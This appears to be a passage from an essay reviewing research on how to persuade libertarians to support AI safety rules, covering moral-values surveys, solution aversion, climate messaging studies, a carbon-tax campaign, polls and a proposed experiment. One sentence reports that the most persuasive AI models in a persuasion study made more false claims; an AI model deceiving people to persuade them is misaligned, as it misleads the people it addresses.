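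*Understanding Libertarian Morality* (Iyer, Koleva and colleagues, 2012) compared 11,994 self-described libertarians with larger numbers of liberals and conservatives, all of whom had visited the research website YourMorals.org between 2007 and 2011. The table gives some of the differences between the groups, measured in standard deviations, which describe how widely people's scores spread. A difference of +0.5 means the average libertarian scores higher than about 69% of the other group, and −1.5 means the average libertarian scores lower than about 93% of it.

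| Trait | Libertarians compared with liberals | Libertarians compared with conservatives |
|---|---|---|
| Support for economic liberty | +2.56 | +0.52 |
| Support for personal liberty | +0.81 | +1.19 |
| Concern about harm to others | −1.15 | −0.34 |
| Loyalty to one's group | +0.13 | −1.05 |
| Respect for authority | +0.06 | −1.42 |
| Concern about purity | −0.02 | −1.57 |
| Resistance to being told what to do | +0.43 | +0.65 |
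| Enjoyment of hard thinking | +0.17 | +0.54 |

Libertarians were also slightly more willing than the other groups to sacrifice one person to save several. If these traits affect persuasion, stories about victims and appeals to patriotism should work less well on libertarians than on many other people, and an argument about expected deaths might work slightly better. A speaker who tells them what they have to accept may provoke them into refusing. But Iyer and colleagues didn't test any messages, so these are hypotheses.

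The website's visitors also chose to take part, and about 80% of the libertarians were men, compared with half of the liberals. This imbalance accounts for some of libertarians' reputation for being unusually rational. On a short test of careful reasoning, libertarians scored 0.31 standard deviations higher than liberals overall, but only 0.18 higher when men were compared with men.

### Whether the remedy changes belief in the problem

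Ball complains that libertarians deny catastrophic risk because they fear state control. Campbell and Kay (2014), in *Solution Aversion*, found something similar with climate change. They showed people a scientific statement about rising temperatures together with a proposed remedy. Among Republicans, 22% accepted the statement when the remedy was government regulation, and 55% did when it relied on the free market. Democrats' answers hardly changed. In another of the studies, about crime, supporters of gun control doubted a problem because they disliked the remedy, so the habit isn't limited to the right.

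The gap of 33 percentage points is large, but the experiments had only 120 to 188 participants each. Even if 60 Republicans took part and half of them read each version, the true gap could plausibly range from 10 to 56 points. Nobody seems to have published a direct replication, so the direction of the effect is more believable than its size.

If the effect is real, libertarians may doubt that AI is dangerous when a speaker begins by proposing a worldwide halt, but may look at the evidence if the speaker begins with liability. However, Campbell and Kay mainly measured belief in a problem, not support for a law. The approach also works only for a speaker who would be satisfied with liability, because an audience that later finds out the speaker wanted a halt will probably feel tricked.

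### Arguments in the audience's own values

Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer, who study political persuasion, think advocates usually argue from their own values instead of their audience's. They asked 93 liberals who supported same-sex marriage to write an argument that would convince conservatives, with a chance to win a $50 bonus if it was persuasive. Only 9% appealed to values that conservatives hold more strongly, such as loyalty, while 74% appealed to liberal ones. About a third contradicted conservative values. In later experiments, arguments that Feinberg and Willer rewrote to fit the audience's values were typically more persuasive.

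More recent evidence for this technique, called moral reframing, is mixed. *Red, white, and blue enough to be green* (Wolsko et al., 2016) reported that patriotic environmental appeals narrowed the gap between conservatives and liberals. Two studies in *The limits of moral framing in promoting pro-environmentalism* (Voit, Twardawski and Fischer, 2026) failed to replicate this.

However, *A megastudy of behavioral interventions* (2026) tested 17 climate messages on 31,324 Americans. One message, which described climate action as protecting the "purity and sanctity" of the land, got Republicans to take financial actions such as donating, according to The Stanford Daily's *Collective climate action is driven by positive messaging, Stanford research finds* (2026). The same message may not work on libertarians, because purity is the value on which they differ most from conservatives in the table.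 A libertarian version would presumably appeal to liberty, but neither of these studies shows whether that works.

Another large study gives a better idea of how much any short message can do. In *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages*, Voelkel, Ashokkumar and colleagues (2026) first retested three well-known strategies on 3,216 people and found little evidence that they worked. They then tested the ten most-cited strategies on 13,544 Americans. Six of the ten changed several attitudes, by 1 to 4 percentage points. The effects were about the same for both parties, which weakens the case for tailoring messages. None increased donations to environmental causes.

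Voelkel's coauthors include Campbell and Feinberg, so it would be hard to dismiss these results as an attack by rivals. Reinhart and Pobis (2026) report in *How to Talk About Climate Change Across Political Divides* that the most effective message for convincing people that the planet has warmed simply described the scientific consensus. A similar message about AI would be harder to write because experts disagree so much about the risk of extinction.

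Experiments also suggest that tailoring messages to the reader matters less than people expect. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) describes large experiments in which AI models tried to change people's political opinions. Using personal data about the reader helped only a little. Messages full of facts and evidence did better, though the most persuasive models also made more false claims.

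### A month of advertisements

Survey researchers pay people to read their messages. In *Tailored messaging increases understanding of climate change* (2021), Matthew Goldberg and colleagues instead tested climate messages in ordinary life, with a month of online advertisements in two competitive congressional districts, one in Missouri and one in Georgia. The videos featured people whom conservatives might trust, including a retired Air Force general and an evangelical climate scientist. The researchers surveyed 1,600 residents before and after the campaign and found that Republicans' understanding of the dangers of climate change had risen by several percentage points. Basis' *How Trusted Messengers in Digital Ads Can Overcome Climate Change Skepticism* reports a 7-point rise in belief among targeted Republicans, but Basis sells advertising software and worked on the campaign.

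This is probably the best evidence that a tailored campaign can change minds on the right, but it has two weaknesses as a guide to persuading libertarians about AI. The software selected conservatives who were "in the middle of the spectrum on climate change beliefs", as Grist reported, and a regular reader of Reason is unlikely to be in the middle on regulation. The researchers also warned that changing people's beliefs "does not always lead to changes in behaviors or policy support", according to The Journalist's Resource.

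Research on climate messages supports that warning. Across 76 American experiments with about 76,000 participants, the messages had an average effect of 0.08 standard deviations, enough to move a typical person from the 50th percentile to the 53rd. The effect was smaller on support for policies than on belief in climate change. This suggests that it may be easier to convince a libertarian that AI models are dangerous than that Congress should act.

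### The attempt to win libertarians to a carbon tax

The closest historical parallel is a campaign by the Niskanen Center, a think tank that Jerry Taylor started in 2014. Taylor had spent more than twenty years at the Cato Institute and had argued against action on climate change. He later said he changed his mind partly because a former Goldman Sachs risk manager argued that society should pay to reduce the risk of a climate catastrophe, as investors do with risks they can't diversify away.

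In 2015, Taylor proposed to conservatives and libertarians that Congress tax carbon and that the government, in return, give up its power to regulate greenhouse gases. Taylor was mostly trying to persuade Republican politicians and their staff, not voters. Free-market writers now discuss similar trades for AI.

The results were small. In 2016, every House Republican who voted supported a resolution condemning carbon taxes. In July 2018, six voted against a similar resolution, and one of them, Carlos Curbelo of Florida, introduced a bill to replace the federal fuel tax with a tax on carbon. Curbelo lost his seat that November. It is unclear how much Niskanen contributed to this shift, since three of the six represented Florida, where rising seas are a local issue. Congress never passed a carbon tax, and in 2022 it subsidised clean energy instead. Taylor announced in 2018 that he had given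 up libertarianism, which probably did not help him persuade libertarians.

Bob Inglis, a Republican congressman from South Carolina, told The Christian Science Monitor (*GOP group aims to educate fellow Republicans on climate change*) that he used to know only that Al Gore wanted action on climate change, "and that was the end of the inquiry for me". Trips to Antarctica and the Great Barrier Reef helped change his mind. He proposed a carbon tax and then lost his 2010 primary by about 71% to 29%, though voters had other complaints about him too.

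A carbon tax may be harder to sell than an AI disclosure law because it visibly raises the price of petrol, while most voters would never notice the cost of a disclosure law. But in both cases, a politician can probably accept the free-market argument for the policy and still have little reason to vote for it.

### Polls on AI rules

Polls make Republicans look easy to persuade about AI rules. Politico's *Poll* (2026) reports that in May 2026 only 13% of Trump voters wanted the federal government to stay out and let the market decide, while about three in four wanted either strict regulations or broad principles. The Hill's *Majority of Republicans support mandatory AI testing* (2026) reports that 71% of Republican voters preferred mandatory safety testing, 17% voluntary testing, and 12% no testing. That poll came from Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for AI rules.

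Liability is popular too. *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* describes a survey of almost 6,200 people, mainly in five Republican states and Michigan, by the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative research group. The institute's *Trump Voters in Red States Oppose AI Accelerationism* reports that Trump voters in those Republican states were more supportive of candidates who would regulate AI companies and make them pay for harm. Voters also agreed more strongly with statements by Pope Leo XIV and Senator Hawley than with one by Marc Andreessen.

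Many of the same people distrust the government that would do the regulating. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 53% of Republicans thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. But Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) reports that 61% of Republicans in a February survey had little or no confidence that the government could regulate AI effectively. Pew data show that this was down from 70% in 2024, while the share among Democrats rose from 54% to 74%. Many people in both parties seem to trust regulators more when their own side appoints them. A libertarian whose distrust doesn't depend on who is president would not change their view in this way.

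A University of Maryland survey is more useful here because respondents considered arguments before answering. The researchers asked whether companies should have to tell the government, on request, how they had trained AI that makes decisions about people. One argument against the rule was that it would be government overreach and violate companies' rights. A majority found this convincing, yet 74% supported the rule, including 77% of Republicans. People can evidently find the libertarian objection convincing and still want the rule, though libertarians may well weigh the objection more heavily.

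None of these polls reports results for libertarians. A poll by the AI Policy Institute (AIPI 2026) recorded whether people had voted for the Libertarian candidate in 2020, and a June AIPI poll did the same for 2024, but the first divides its results only among Democrats, Republicans and independents. The reason is probably that a representative sample of 1,000 voters would include only about 12 people who voted Libertarian in 2020, or four who did in 2024, which is far too few to analyse.

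*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports an experiment comparing how people on the political left and right chose between hypothetical packages of AI regulation. Those who saw AI as more of a risk than an opportunity were much keener on rules that put safety ahead of innovation. Their view of the risk made less difference to whether they wanted the government or private bodies in charge, and left and right differed only modestly on that question. If libertarians are similar, convincing them that AI is dangerous may make them want more safety but not a government agency. They could reasonably ask for private certifiers instead.

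Opinions may also be dividing along party lines. The Washington Times (2026) reported in May that Republicans and Democrats had viewed AI companies about equally in 2024, but that Republicans had since become more favourable and Democrats much less so. If AI becomes another party issue, the polls above could soon be out of date. Answering a poll also takes no commitment, so even current results don't show that voters would punish a senator who blocked a bill.

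### Tests of AI risk messages

Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes the most relevant message test, which used focus groups of conservative and liberal men and women. The groups met in July and August, around the time the Hugging Face breach became widely known. In a dial test, participants turn a dial as they listen to show how they feel about each part of a script.

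The first script said people should worry about catastrophe because Musk, Altman and Amodei had warned about it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the second round, Engagious replaced these warnings with a simple account of the breach, which most participants had not heard of. Many were horrified, and the idea of a catastrophe no longer seemed far-fetched to them. Conservatives then accepted regulation "grudgingly". In both rounds, they preferred specific measures, such as incident reports and a way to switch off AI in a crisis, to "more regulation".

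This is weak evidence that a speaker should describe what happened instead of listing famous people who are worried. The groups were small and not random samples, and Engagious changed other parts of the script at the same time, for example by admitting that the danger sounded like science fiction. The events of the summer were also in the news between the two rounds.

In the first round, participants supported six proposed rules whether or not they worried about future catastrophes. This finding may matter more for libertarians who doubt that AI could cause a disaster. Some conservative men objected that American rules would not bind China, but most of those men wanted a binding international agreement. Libertarians are very unlikely to ask for such an agreement, so conservatives are an imperfect substitute for them.

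The right messenger could still help. In a survey experiment on climate change, corrections worked best when they came from Republicans speaking against their own party's interest. An AI executive who warns about AI may not be speaking against interest, since the warning also advertises how powerful the product is. A known opponent of regulation who supports one narrow rule is more like the Republicans in the experiment.

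The messages that do best in tests on the general public would probably annoy free-market readers. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) reports a test on 1,063 people, in which messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise the public and messages about existential risk did worst in every demographic group. One likely objection to the jobs message is that economists don't usually count job losses as an externality.

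A longer discussion may do more than a short message. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports on a talk and two-sided conversation at Harvard. The audience's median estimate of the chance of existential catastrophe, if AI development continued unimpeded, rose from 50% before the event to 70% afterwards. People who already knew more about the subject changed their estimates less. The shift is far larger than any in the climate experiments, but there was no control group, and people who choose to attend an event about extinction and start at 50% are not a typical audience. Cato's analysts would be even less typical, and they already know the arguments.

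### An experiment on libertarians

A proper test would recruit people who call themselves libertarian and also oppose most regulation when asked about particular policies. The second condition matters because 41% of the self-described libertarians in Pew's survey thought business regulation was necessary. Researchers would then randomly assign each person to read one of five texts.

| Group | Evidence and argument | Proposed rule |
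|---|---|---|
| Control | An article on an unrelated subject | None |
| Standard | The Hugging Face breach, then experts' warnings | Disclosure |
| Unpaid costs | The breach, then why a company can't pay for a disaster | Disclosure |
| State power | The breach, then why a narrow law could restrain officials | Disclosure |
| Licensing | The breach, then experts' warnings | Approval before release |

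Comparing the third and fourth groups with the second would show whether arguments written for libertarians persuade them more than an ordinary safety message does. Comparing the second group with the fifth would test solution aversion, because both read the same evidence and only the rule differs. Reinero, Sinclair and colleagues (2026) asked participants about their most important moral value instead of guessing it from their politics. Researchers running this experiment should ask too, since a libertarian who cares most about prosperity may respond differently from one who cares most about rights.

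Everyone except the control group should also read the best free-market objection to the proposed rule, as they would in a real debate. The main outcome would be support for a disclosure law, measured on a scale from 0 to 100 a week before reading and again two weeks after. The researchers should also ask all participants how dangerous they think AI is and offer them the chance to write to their representative for or against an actual bill, such as the FRONTIER Act.

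The sample would have to be large, because the effect is likely to be small. Suppose the standard deviation of answers is 28 points, and the correlation between people's first and second answers is 0.8. For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between two groups at the usual 5% significance level, the researchers would need:

people per group = 15.7 × 28² × (1 − 0.8²) ÷ (difference in points)²

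The researchers would need about 1,100 libertarians per group, or 5,500 in all, to detect a difference of 2 points. If one adult in ten qualifies, they would have to screen 55,000 people. They would need only about 1,400 libertarians in all to detect a difference of 4 points. Without the first survey, they would need nearly three times as many people in either case. With 1,100 per group, they could also detect an increase in letters supporting the bill from 10% of participants to about 14%.

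These numbers are high but achievable, since Iyer and colleagues reached nearly 12,000 libertarians in under four years through one website. A free-market magazine could run a cheaper version by randomly sending its subscribers different versions of the same article and counting how many readers of each version write to Congress. Its subscribers probably include more of the people who write and lobby about AI than a national sample would.
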